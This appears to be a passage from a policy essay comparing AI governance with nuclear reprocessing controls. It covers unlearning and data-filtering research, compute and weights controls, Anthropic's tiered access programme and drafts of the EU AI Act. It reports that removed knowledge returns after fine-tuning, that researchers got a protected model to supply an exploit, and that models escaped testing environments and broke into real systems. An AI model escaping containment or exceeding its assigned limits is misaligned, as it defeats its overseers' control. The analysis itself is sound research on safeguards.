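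According to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), virtually any plutonium can be used in a weapon, although some kinds are less convenient and efficient than others. This includes reactor-grade plutonium, which forms in ordinary power station fuel and differs somewhat from the plutonium that governments make for weapons. If reactor-grade plutonium were useless in a bomb, La Hague's output would be harmless and Ford would have had little to fear from civil reprocessing. The passage comes from a longer study by the department, *Nonproliferation and arms control assessment of weapons-usable fissile material storage*.

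Alexander DeVolpi disagrees. He describes lower-quality nuclear material as "effectively demilitarized", says nobody has confirmed that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in a weapon, and finds it far-fetched that any military would stock it. His last point applies to militaries that have better material. A government with no other plutonium might accept a worse weapon, and rules on reprocessing have to allow for that.

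Engineers have also tried to redesign reprocessing plants so that plutonium always comes out mixed with other materials from the used fuel. President George W. Bush's administration hoped that countries using PUREX would eventually switch to such processes. *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (Bari, Cheng and colleagues, 2009) reports an assessment of three of them by specialists from several American national laboratories. The specialists considered how difficult, slow and costly it would be for a government without nuclear weapons to misuse such a plant, and how likely inspectors would be to notice. They also considered theft by people outside government.

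Bari and colleagues found that the new processes offer "only a modest improvement" over PUREX, mainly against thieves and terrorists. A government able to run such a complex plant would have the resources to obtain pure plutonium anyway. If it prepared before breaking its commitments, it might obtain it before other governments agreed on a response. By the same reasoning, Japan's agreement to store its plutonium mixed with uranium offers more protection against a thief than against a future Japanese government. Some of the new processes would also make the plutonium harder to measure, and therefore harder for inspectors to account for.

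The laboratories' specialists examined whether a different process could reduce the risk, and still recommended limiting reprocessing to "a small number of states with strong nonproliferation credentials", along with better safeguards.

The hope persists in *Used nuclear fuel recycling* (2026), which makes the case for an American recycling industry and argues that government and companies can now deal with proliferation as well as cost and waste. It describes the newer methods as simpler and more modular than PUREX, and predicts that they will be cheaper. But its example, pyroprocessing, is one of the three processes that the laboratories assessed in 2009. Their main objection concerned what a capable government could do with the plant, and making the plant simpler or cheaper would not address that objection.

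### Refusals, filters and removal after training

An AI developer can try at several points to keep a model from helping with harm. After the general training, for example, the developer can show the model many harmful requests and adjust its weights so that it declines them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place.

Developers can filter requests with a classifier, a separate program that reads the user's request, the main model's answer, or both, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. The classifier is often a smaller AI model. It runs on the provider's computers, so it protects hosted access but is not part of the weights that people download from an open-weight developer.

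Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. In RMU, a widely used method, the developer gives the model text on the unwanted subject and adjusts the weights to scramble its internal response, while keeping its response to other text roughly the same. If this worked, a developer could train one model on everything and then delete the dangerous knowledge.

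People can weaken all of these protections, some much more easily than others. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) say the protections share this weakness because an ability is "extremely hard to remove" once the underlying model has it.

Unlearning can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on three open-weight models. It tested them with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice quiz on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. One model, Qwen3.5, scored 83.2% before treatment and 44.1% after unlearning with RMU. After further ordinary training in following instructions, on data with the life-science material removed, its score rose to 78.3%.

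Companies routinely do this kind of training when they adapt a model to their own work. A firm building a tutoring service on the treated model could therefore restore most of the removed biology knowledge without realizing it, so a regulator could not assume that the knowledge would stay removed.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids having to remove dangerous knowledge from the model later, because the model never reads the dangerous text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They compiled a list of telltale terms and set aside any document that contained at least two of them. In one version of the filter, a small model then read some of these documents and let the harmless ones back in. The strictest filter removed more than 8% of the documents. Running the filters took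 less than 1% of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues found it hard to measure what the models didn't know, because someone could score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made another version of the test in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on subjects unrelated to biology.

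The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). The models still resisted learning it. Earlier protections had typically failed within several hundred steps, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over the methods they compared.

The models were weak, however. The team trained them only until the unfiltered version scored 50% on the public quiz, so there was much less knowledge to keep out than in Qwen3.5. A filtered model could also answer questions about a biology paper when given the paper. This matters more now that many AI products search the web, although a person who can find the paper may not need the model's help to read it. None of the protections the team tested, alone or combined, withstood every kind of attack.

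Rathi and Radford made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of related biology. An unfiltered model could match the performance of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss on tests of biology, other sciences or the humanities.

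In these experiments, the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a much larger model. The models that had seen no medical tokens also learned to refuse medical questions better than the ordinary model did, which is evidence against the worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

Filters miss some dangerous text and remove some useful science. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Making a filter stricter reduces the first kind of error but increases the second, and loosening it does the reverse.

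Shilov and colleagues trained a model on the dangerous text but confined what it learned to one part of the weights. Documents marked as biology changed only that part, which the researchers set to zero after training. In a small model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, this gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. It made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. The removal was about as durable as filtering. Bringing the model's biology back to an ordinary level took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU.

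In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. A developer could remove any module after training, so one training run could produce several versions of the model. The method closely matched data filtering in models of up to five billion parameters. It did better than filtering when half the training text was unlabelled, because much of what the model learned from unlabelled virology text still went into the virology module. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, but not what people could do with the models' help.

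These methods require a developer to plan the separation before training begins. Jin and colleagues wanted a method that worked on existing models. They chose models built from many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. They added new experts, trained the model to send hazardous material to them, and then removed them. A light round of RMU dealt with some of what remained. The table gives percentage scores on the biology quiz and a similar cybersecurity quiz. The last two columns show the scores after the same course of ordinary further training.

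| Model and subject | Original | Experts removed | Experts removed, then further training | RMU, then further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 51.2 |
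| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 |

The removal lasted much better than RMU in most cases, but Intern-S2 recovered almost half of the biology score it had lost. O'Brien's warning about the quiz makes the middling scores hard to interpret, since a model could score in the forties with little knowledge. But the gap between 42.8% and 78.3% is too wide to dismiss for that reason. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers can use the text that a filter would discard to make a model harder to retrain on the subject.

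### What the neighbouring subjects lose

The average loss of general ability in these studies looks small, but it can be much larger in subjects close to the removed material. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen3.5 fell from 82.4% to 77.2% when Jin and colleagues removed the hazardous biology, and the other two models lost four to six points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the test's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the loss. These figures imply a fall of around 20 points in those subjects and one to three points on the rest of the test.

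A less crude method might do better, but some of this loss probably comes from the overlap between the subjects. RMU works quite differently from cutting out the experts, yet on Gemma 4 it removed about as much hazardous knowledge and did similar damage to ordinary biology, with scores in the neighbouring subjects of 60.4% and 59.8%. Rathi and Radford had more hopeful results, removing medical knowledge with no visible loss on biology tests, but their models were far smaller and knew less biology to begin with.

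All of these methods separate knowledge by subject rather than by purpose. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may need the same virology, and removing it makes a model safer by making it useless to both. The methods separate virology from uses that never needed it, such as translating, sorting CVs and suggesting recipes, but they don't separate its good uses from its bad ones.

That is still a large achievement, because most people wouldn't notice if a model lacked specialist virology, much as most countries with nuclear power have kept it without reprocessing. The loss affects a fairly small group, many of whom work in universities, hospitals and drug companies that a provider can identify. Jin et al. and Roland et al. both propose giving authorised users the full version and everyone else the reduced one.

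For biology, then, the claim that training must produce both the useful and the harmful output is weaker than it first appeared. A provider that says its model is not for work on dangerous pathogens could design the model to be unsuited to that work, and a regulator could test whether it is. The regulator would need better tests than a multiple-choice quiz in which the longest answer is often the correct one.

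Nobody has published a test of these methods on a model as capable as the best ones of late 2026, and Roland and colleagues say their results may not extend to that scale. Dangerous help may also come to depend less on specialist facts. OpenAI has warned about models that can guide laboratory experiments, which partly requires reasoning well about what the user reports. A filter can remove papers on a virus, but removing the ability to work out why an experiment failed would damage the model for every scientist.

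### Finding flaws in software

Cybersecurity is easier to separate than biology, judging by the quizzes alone. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge, scores on the cybersecurity quiz fell close to chance and mostly stayed there, while MMLU scores dropped by less than 2.5 points on every model.

But the quiz tests knowledge about attacks, not the ability to find a flaw in a program. Jin and colleagues also reported no test of programming, the useful skill most likely to suffer. In one sign of wider damage, Gemma 4's score on a set of mathematics word problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6% when they removed cybersecurity, although it recovered to 69.9% after further training. The experiment by Roland and colleagues has a similar gap, because they trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and left ordinary computer code in the core of the model.

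A model can become good at finding security flaws without special training, as Mythos Preview did while also getting better at fixing them. The overlap is hard to avoid because engineers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Even a working attack has a legitimate use, since security engineers often build one to prove that a flaw is serious.

No particular collection of documents holds this skill, so there is little a developer could filter out of the training data to remove it. A developer could leave out all computer code, but the model would then be useless for programming, one of the main things people want from it. Roland and colleagues concede that where harmful and wanted abilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

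Harmful output is easier to separate from useful output in specialist biology than in the search for software flaws. Much of the dangerous biology consists of facts that few users need and that appear in identifiable texts. Finding software flaws relies on a general skill that millions of people use every day. Reprocessing is closer to the software case, because attempts to make plutonium usable only as fuel have gained time or hindered thieves but have not stopped a determined government.

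Some separation is possible in cybersecurity, but it comes later, when somebody uses the model. A model can help to find a flaw and still refuse to write a ransom note or plan the disruption of a hospital. A filter can also consider the rest of the conversation, including any sign that the user has permission to test the system. Both safeguards require a new judgement about purpose for every request. They are also less reliable than using a model that lacks the harmful ability, because an attacker and a security engineer may want exactly the same help.

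Filtering requests is less effective when the danger does not begin with a user. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, found during the summer of 2026 that models had escaped from internal testing environments. Some had broken into real systems while pursuing an assigned objective. A filter for malicious requests might not flag the original instruction.

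On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its filters, or "misuse classifiers", which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", CyberScoop reported. The pause has delayed some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

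The decision is good evidence about the state of the technology, because Anthropic bears the cost of the delay and has a strong commercial reason to release the useful part of a model alone if it can. For now it is holding back both parts. Anthropic also set the standard itself, so another developer with similar filters could judge them adequate and release its model.

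## Is there anything in AI that can be counted and withheld, as plutonium can?

As long as developers cannot reliably separate a model's harmful abilities from its useful ones, a government that wants to limit the harm may have to limit who gets the model. To do that, it needs something that inspectors can count and suppliers can withhold. Plutonium suits this unusually well. It barely exists in nature, so anyone who wants it must run a reactor and then a separation plant. Instruments can detect and identify it by its radioactivity. A kilogram in a warhead can't also be in a fuel rod, and stealing a kilogram reduces the stock by that amount. The amount needed for a weapon changes little over time, so the IAEA can plan its inspections around a fixed figure.

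AI offers three candidates: the chips on which developers train and run models, the training run, and the finished weights.

### Computing chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware. A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but a chip is an object that a supplier can refuse to sell. Chips are also easy to count, and the thousands that a leading developer needs fill a large building and draw a lot of electricity.

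The supply of AI chips is also more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. They also suggest an international register of chips. Their co-author Belfield went further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), proposing that only countries with AI rules certified by an international agency should be able to import the most advanced chips. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with chips in place of nuclear technology.

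Horowitz and Kahn objected in 2025 that smugglers were already getting chips past export controls, and later evidence supports them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. Leading developers spend far more than that, so this network alone could not have equipped one of them, but the figure covers only what investigators found. Radioactivity can reveal plutonium at a border, but Sastry and colleagues point out that chips aren't radioactive, so a customs officer has to open the box or trust the paperwork.

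Export controls can matter even if some hardware gets past them, because so few countries have that hardware. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Most other governments could not train a leading model at home even without export controls.

The number of chips an owner has limits what they could train, much as the size of a reprocessing plant limits how much plutonium it can separate. But a register of chips would not show what their owners did with them, because the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next.

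### Training runs

Sastry and colleagues compare training with uranium enrichment. Mines supply ore, which an enrichment plant turns into uranium that is either fit only for power stations or concentrated enough for a bomb. Factories supply chips, which a training run uses to produce a model whose abilities fall below or above some chosen level. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor both. Sastry and colleagues admit that the comparison is inexact. Chips carry out the training, so they are more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than like ore.

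They also admit that a highly capable model has a wider range of possible uses than enriched uranium, which weakens the comparison more. Inspectors can measure enrichment as a percentage, and a country that stays at the low end can still run ordinary power stations. Limiting a model's general ability would reduce its ordinary usefulness along with the danger. Reprocessing, which has no such percentage, is a closer match for training.

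The computing used to train a model can at least be measured. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as training GPT-2. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. It would require about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses, so a company would struggle to hide it.

Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before a large run and later submit a risk assessment. He also describes how an auditor could look for undeclared runs by sending a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing, so a company could keep its methods private.

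Governments might prefer to regulate a model's abilities directly, but they often discover those only after training. Belfield therefore uses the amount of computing as a stand-in, as the AI Act does in part. The stand-in becomes less reliable over time. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a worldwide means of halting the largest training runs, but concede that better methods would soon make any fixed limit outdated. The IAEA does not have this problem with plutonium. They suggest lowering the limit when a new model matches an earlier one's test results with less computing. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rule, which is the spread of controls that Toner warns about.

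Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which keeps the number of companies at the frontier small. But the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. The best figures are for running models. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that using a system as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. Training costs may not have fallen as fast, and Gomes stresses that training is still the main obstacle for most countries.

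A rule on training can therefore cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability and perhaps the next few, but not everyone who reaches it later. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that controls on computing may affect when an ability becomes widely available rather than whether it does.

Secrecy is another difficulty between rival countries. Sastry and colleagues think that, with current techniques, monitoring what chips compute is probably too intrusive for an international agreement, and that even a visit to count the chips might reveal other secrets. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's forecast that AI will be hard to inspect. Belfield's late-reply test is meant to reduce the problem, but it would show only that a chip was busy, and an inspector might still want to know what it was being used for.

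### Weights

A thief would most want the weights, which are also the hardest of the three to account for. An IAEA inspector can discover a theft because plutonium is missing. Someone who steals a model copies it and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would never reveal the theft.

Companies have to rely on keeping thieves out, and in 2024 they were not well prepared to do so. Belfield cites the research institute RAND, which had defined five levels of security for model weights. No company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a major power's intelligence service would be harder still. Two years later, Anthropic still gave security as a reason for delaying its next model.

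A developer can also give the weights away, and Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel. Knowledge of weapon design has spread over the decades without producing many new nuclear states, because a government with a design still needs the material. Published weights, by contrast, let a person with moderate expertise skip the most expensive stage of building a model. Releasing them is closer to handing out plutonium than to publishing a weapon design, except that weights can be copied without limit. People with the weights can also remove a model's protections, often at little cost.

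How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released R1, which Gomes describes as an open-weight model pitched as a rival to the leading systems at a fraction of the cost. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's o1, which is also a reasoning model. This suggests a gap of months rather than years, though one case does not settle how large the gap is today. Smaller models have also become easier to run. The Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, included versions that people could run on their own machines, with official instructions.

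If an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws appeared after a similar interval, withholding Mythos's weights would have provided a few months of Toner's adaptation buffer. But a government can secure such a delay only if every developer able to build such a model, including those in other countries, withholds the weights.

### Fuel without the plant

Ford faced a similar problem in 1976. The United States supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports by then, and he acknowledged that no country could control the spread of reprocessing alone. He asked suppliers to offer their customers "fuel services, instead of sensitive technology or facilities". The United States would give binding letters of intent to supply fuel to countries that accepted restraints on reprocessing and enrichment. It would also negotiate agreements on what happened to their used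 fuel, for example by providing fresh fuel in return.

Under hosted access, a provider supplies the model's answers but keeps the weights, much as a nuclear supplier can provide reactor fuel but keep the plant. Hosted access gives the supplier more control in one respect, because a provider can cut off a customer at once, whereas a country that quarrels with its supplier still has the fuel it has received.

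The comparison is weaker when it comes to how dangerous the product is on delivery. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power station is too weakly enriched for a bomb, so the customer would have to enrich it further or extract plutonium after using it. A model's answer, such as working attack code, can be harmful as soon as the customer receives it. Ford's suppliers could reduce the risk from a customer by choosing what to ship, but a company that sells hosted access still has to judge each customer's requests.

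Customers also have to trust the supplier. Ford knew that foreign buyers feared "arbitrary new controls" being imposed long after they had signed contracts for power stations and fuel, and he wanted export laws that would keep supplies dependable. AI customers faced this problem in June 2026, when the American export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals wherever they lived and took effect immediately, on 12 June. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

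The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. A firm in Brazil or Germany that had built a product on Fable had no part in these negotiations and had done nothing to cause the interruption. It might reasonably decide that an open-weight model on its own computers would be safer to build on, even if it was less capable.

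Ford's remedy was to have several countries supply fuel, so that no customer depended on one government. The same remedy would help in AI, but the supplying governments would have to agree on what to withhold. Otherwise a customer refused by one supplier could go to another.

### One model for two groups of users

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are an example of controlling access according to who the user is. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong protections in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

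Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports that Fable blocks most questions about research biology and many about cybersecurity, and passes them to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Mythos has looser protections. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos accurately modelled the protein shells of 28 of 34 harmless viruses of a kind that some therapies use to deliver drugs. A filter on biology might obstruct this sort of research, which is a good reason to have a second version.

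The arrangement began in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Fable's protections triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though they sometimes caught harmless requests. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software flaws despite its protections and, in one case, to supply an exploit. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), their report prompted the export order. Anthropic then added a classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

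Deutscher reports that Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe request. That is a real improvement for programmers, but without Fable 5.1's error rate, nobody can work out how many people the filter still wrongly blocks.

Access for security work runs through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. They cover Mythos and some of the company's other models.

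| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems, and building tools for them | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

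An individual applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation gives its legal name and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model. For the second tier, a company's own testing team must also provide evidence of its security programme and its members' skills. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days and for the second within two weeks.

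After approving members, Anthropic generally keeps records of what they do so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. Some organisations are exempt from this record-keeping, which presumably leaves the company less to check later. A firm needs separate approval to use the model on behalf of clients, and so far Anthropic has not opened applications for products that let those clients instruct the model themselves. Similarly, under American nuclear law, a foreign customer generally needs consent before it reprocesses American fuel.

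### Purpose as a test, checked by the provider

Anthropic's reasons for turning an organisation down, as listed in an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, were largely about purpose. They included the nature of the organisation's work, the risk that someone would divert the model's abilities, and whom the work was ultimately for. Anthropic said it was more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the risk that they would pass on the abilities or put them to another use. An official deciding whether to sell a reprocessing plant would consider many of the same things.

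So purpose still matters even when access to the model is controlled. Anthropic withholds the less restricted version from the public regardless of stated purpose, then considers purpose when someone asks for an exception. The EU controls exports of dual-use goods in a similar order, first listing the items that need permission and then asking about the end-user.

This is a better test of purpose than a provider's statement about its own model. It concerns a particular user, who has to support the claim with evidence, and the company can compare the claim with what the user does afterwards. It also partly answers Ford's worry that a sincere government might change its mind. A government that does so still has the plutonium it separated. The company can withdraw a security firm's access the same day the firm turns to crime, though the firm would still know about any flaws it had already found.

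But none of this evidence is as firm as a count of plutonium, and some of it is only another promise. A company can falsely confirm that it has permission for its tests, and a test may look exactly the same with or without permission. An honest company can also employ a dishonest tester, which is one reason Anthropic limits the number of users and requires background checks for the two higher tiers.

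The larger problem is who controls access. Anthropic earns money from the customers it approves and reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days but cannot appeal to an independent body. The US government also takes part in top-tier decisions, so a foreign power company may need approval from officials who do not answer to its country's voters. South Korea had a similar complaint about reprocessing. Published criteria and an independent appeal would make the decisions easier to challenge, but they would not make the system international.

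### Whether restriction can make people less safe

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models may displace risks instead of reducing them. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and AI chips in the data centres of only 30 of those. An organisation without such chips can send its data to a foreign provider or run a smaller open-weight model on the servers it has. If governments removed the second option, he expects more dependence on foreign companies, more unofficial use, and a move to providers outside Western regulation, which would leave officials less able to see how people were using AI.

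His evidence for unofficial use includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers by the research firm Gartner, which found that 69% of their organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people evade bans at work. But a restriction on dangerous abilities would achieve nothing only if would-be attackers who couldn't get the best model found another just as good, and the survey doesn't show that they would.

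The June suspension gives Gomes's argument some support. Defenders could no longer use Mythos 5 to find flaws, while an attacker with a different model could carry on. American officials seem to have recognised the problem, since they restored access for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure before lifting the order, though defenders in other countries had to wait.

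Supporters of restriction can reply that Gomes objects mainly to restriction "without governed alternatives". He expects people to stay within a monitored system more often if it includes subsidised access, which hosted models could provide. They can also point out that a government can loosen a restriction that proves too strict, as the United States did after less than three weeks, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. This is a strong reason to start with hosted access for a model that would give serious help with a catastrophic attack. It is a poor reason to restrict a model that drafts letters or helps a clinic translate its leaflets, especially if the clinic has no dependable connection to a foreign provider.

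Gomes concedes that open weights let people remove protections, but says this risk is inseparable from the benefit to poorer countries. He proposes letting the weights circulate widely and putting the controls in chips that can report or limit what they run. He acknowledges that older chips would lack these features and that such monitoring could threaten civil liberties. By his own account, people also already run compact models on consumer hardware. Controls designed for data centres would not reach those machines, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Once a dangerous ability fits on a home computer and somebody has published the weights, there is nothing left to withhold, and people have to rely on laws against the harmful use and on defences built beforehand.

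## What happened when EU law sorted AI by intended purpose

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI by the purpose its provider declared. If the argument from reprocessing is right, such a law should run into trouble, because a regulator would learn too little from the declaration. EU lawmakers revised the treatment of general-purpose AI several times before adopting the Act in 2024, and the drafts show where declared purpose was a workable basis for rules and where it wasn't.

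Suppose a hotel chain receives 400 applications for ten jobs. It already pays for a general-purpose chatbot, sold to help with any kind of writing. A manager uploads the CVs and asks the chatbot to pick the best thirty. The provider never planned for this use, but could easily have foreseen it.

### The proposal of 2021

In a White Paper published in February 2020, before the bill, the Commission proposed to treat an application of AI as high-risk if both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks. Boine and Rolnick argue that recent scandals had shaped lawmakers' idea of AI, including those over COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used people's Facebook activity to target political messages. The tools in both cases relied on fairly simple statistics, and each had one purpose. Regulating by declared purpose suits such tools because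 a regulator who knows what a tool is for can foresee most of what could go wrong.

Under the 2021 proposal, a system was high-risk if its provider intended it for a use listed in Annex III. The list included screening and filtering job applications, so a dedicated CV sorter would clearly be high-risk. Its provider would have to manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, document how it worked and design it so that people could oversee it.

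The assistant's provider would have had none of these duties, because it had advertised the assistant for writing and had not mentioned hiring. It was unclear whether the hotel chain would have had them instead. Under Article 28 of the proposal, a company took over the provider's duties if it changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk, but the assistant wasn't high-risk. The chain might therefore have screened 400 people with a system that nobody had checked for use in hiring.

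### The Council changes its mind

The governments of the member states, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, took up general-purpose systems a year before ChatGPT appeared. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, circulated a partial rewrite of the draft Act, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). A new Article 52a provided that general-purpose AI systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling or using one would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the explanatory passage accompanying the article. That passage covers both open-source and commercial systems, and its examples include speech recognition, question answering and translation.

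Boine and Rolnick later made the same observation about purpose, but they concluded that different rules were needed, whereas Slovenia had concluded that none were. Slovenia's conclusion follows if every duty depends on purpose, because the provider of a product without a purpose then has no duties. Open Future, a European think tank, notes that such a system would still have come under the Act if combined with a high-risk application. The hotel chain would then presumably have had all the duties, or a software firm would have if it had turned the assistant into a recruitment tool.

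France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed this policy in May. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explains that the French text deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. These placed some duties on providers of general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. In the revised explanatory passage, the Council of the EU (2022) described general-purpose systems as "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". Within six months, the Council had stopped treating generality as the lack of a purpose and begun treating it as a kind of purpose.

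In December 2022 ministers adopted a similar text as their negotiating position, the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022). It left the Commission to decide later, in a separate legal act, how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to consult and assess the impact, including technical feasibility, according to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary for technology lawyers. Under Article 4c, a provider could avoid the high-risk requirements by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

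The assistant's provider could therefore have avoided the high-risk requirements by ruling out recruitment and the other high-risk uses in good faith. If it then learned that hotels were screening applicants anyway, it would have had to take steps to stop them.

BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, had objected in November that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The complaint has some merit, since a provider would have had duties because of what a customer might do. But without those duties, the hotel chain would have carried the burden, and it knew far less about the system.

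### Parliament's duties for foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers adopted their position. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), the European Parliament's version of 14 June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of systems like ChatGPT.

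Article 28b of that version set duties for the provider of a foundation model, which Parliament defined as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Before selling one, the provider would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- check whether its data sources were suitable and whether they introduced bias;
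- design and test the model for adequate performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- write documentation for downstream companies and register the model in an EU database.

These duties applied whatever the provider said the model was for, and whether it sold the model alone or inside a product. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, as saying that lawmakers wanted developers to deal with faults such as language bias early, regardless of the final application. This was close to control of the activity, but Parliament did not propose to license or forbid any training, and a company could build any foundation model if it met the duties.

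The hotel's applicants would have benefited only indirectly. A developer that tests a model for bias may remove some of it, but general tests can't show whether the assistant treats receptionist applicants fairly. Parliament also kept the list of high-risk uses.

### The final Act

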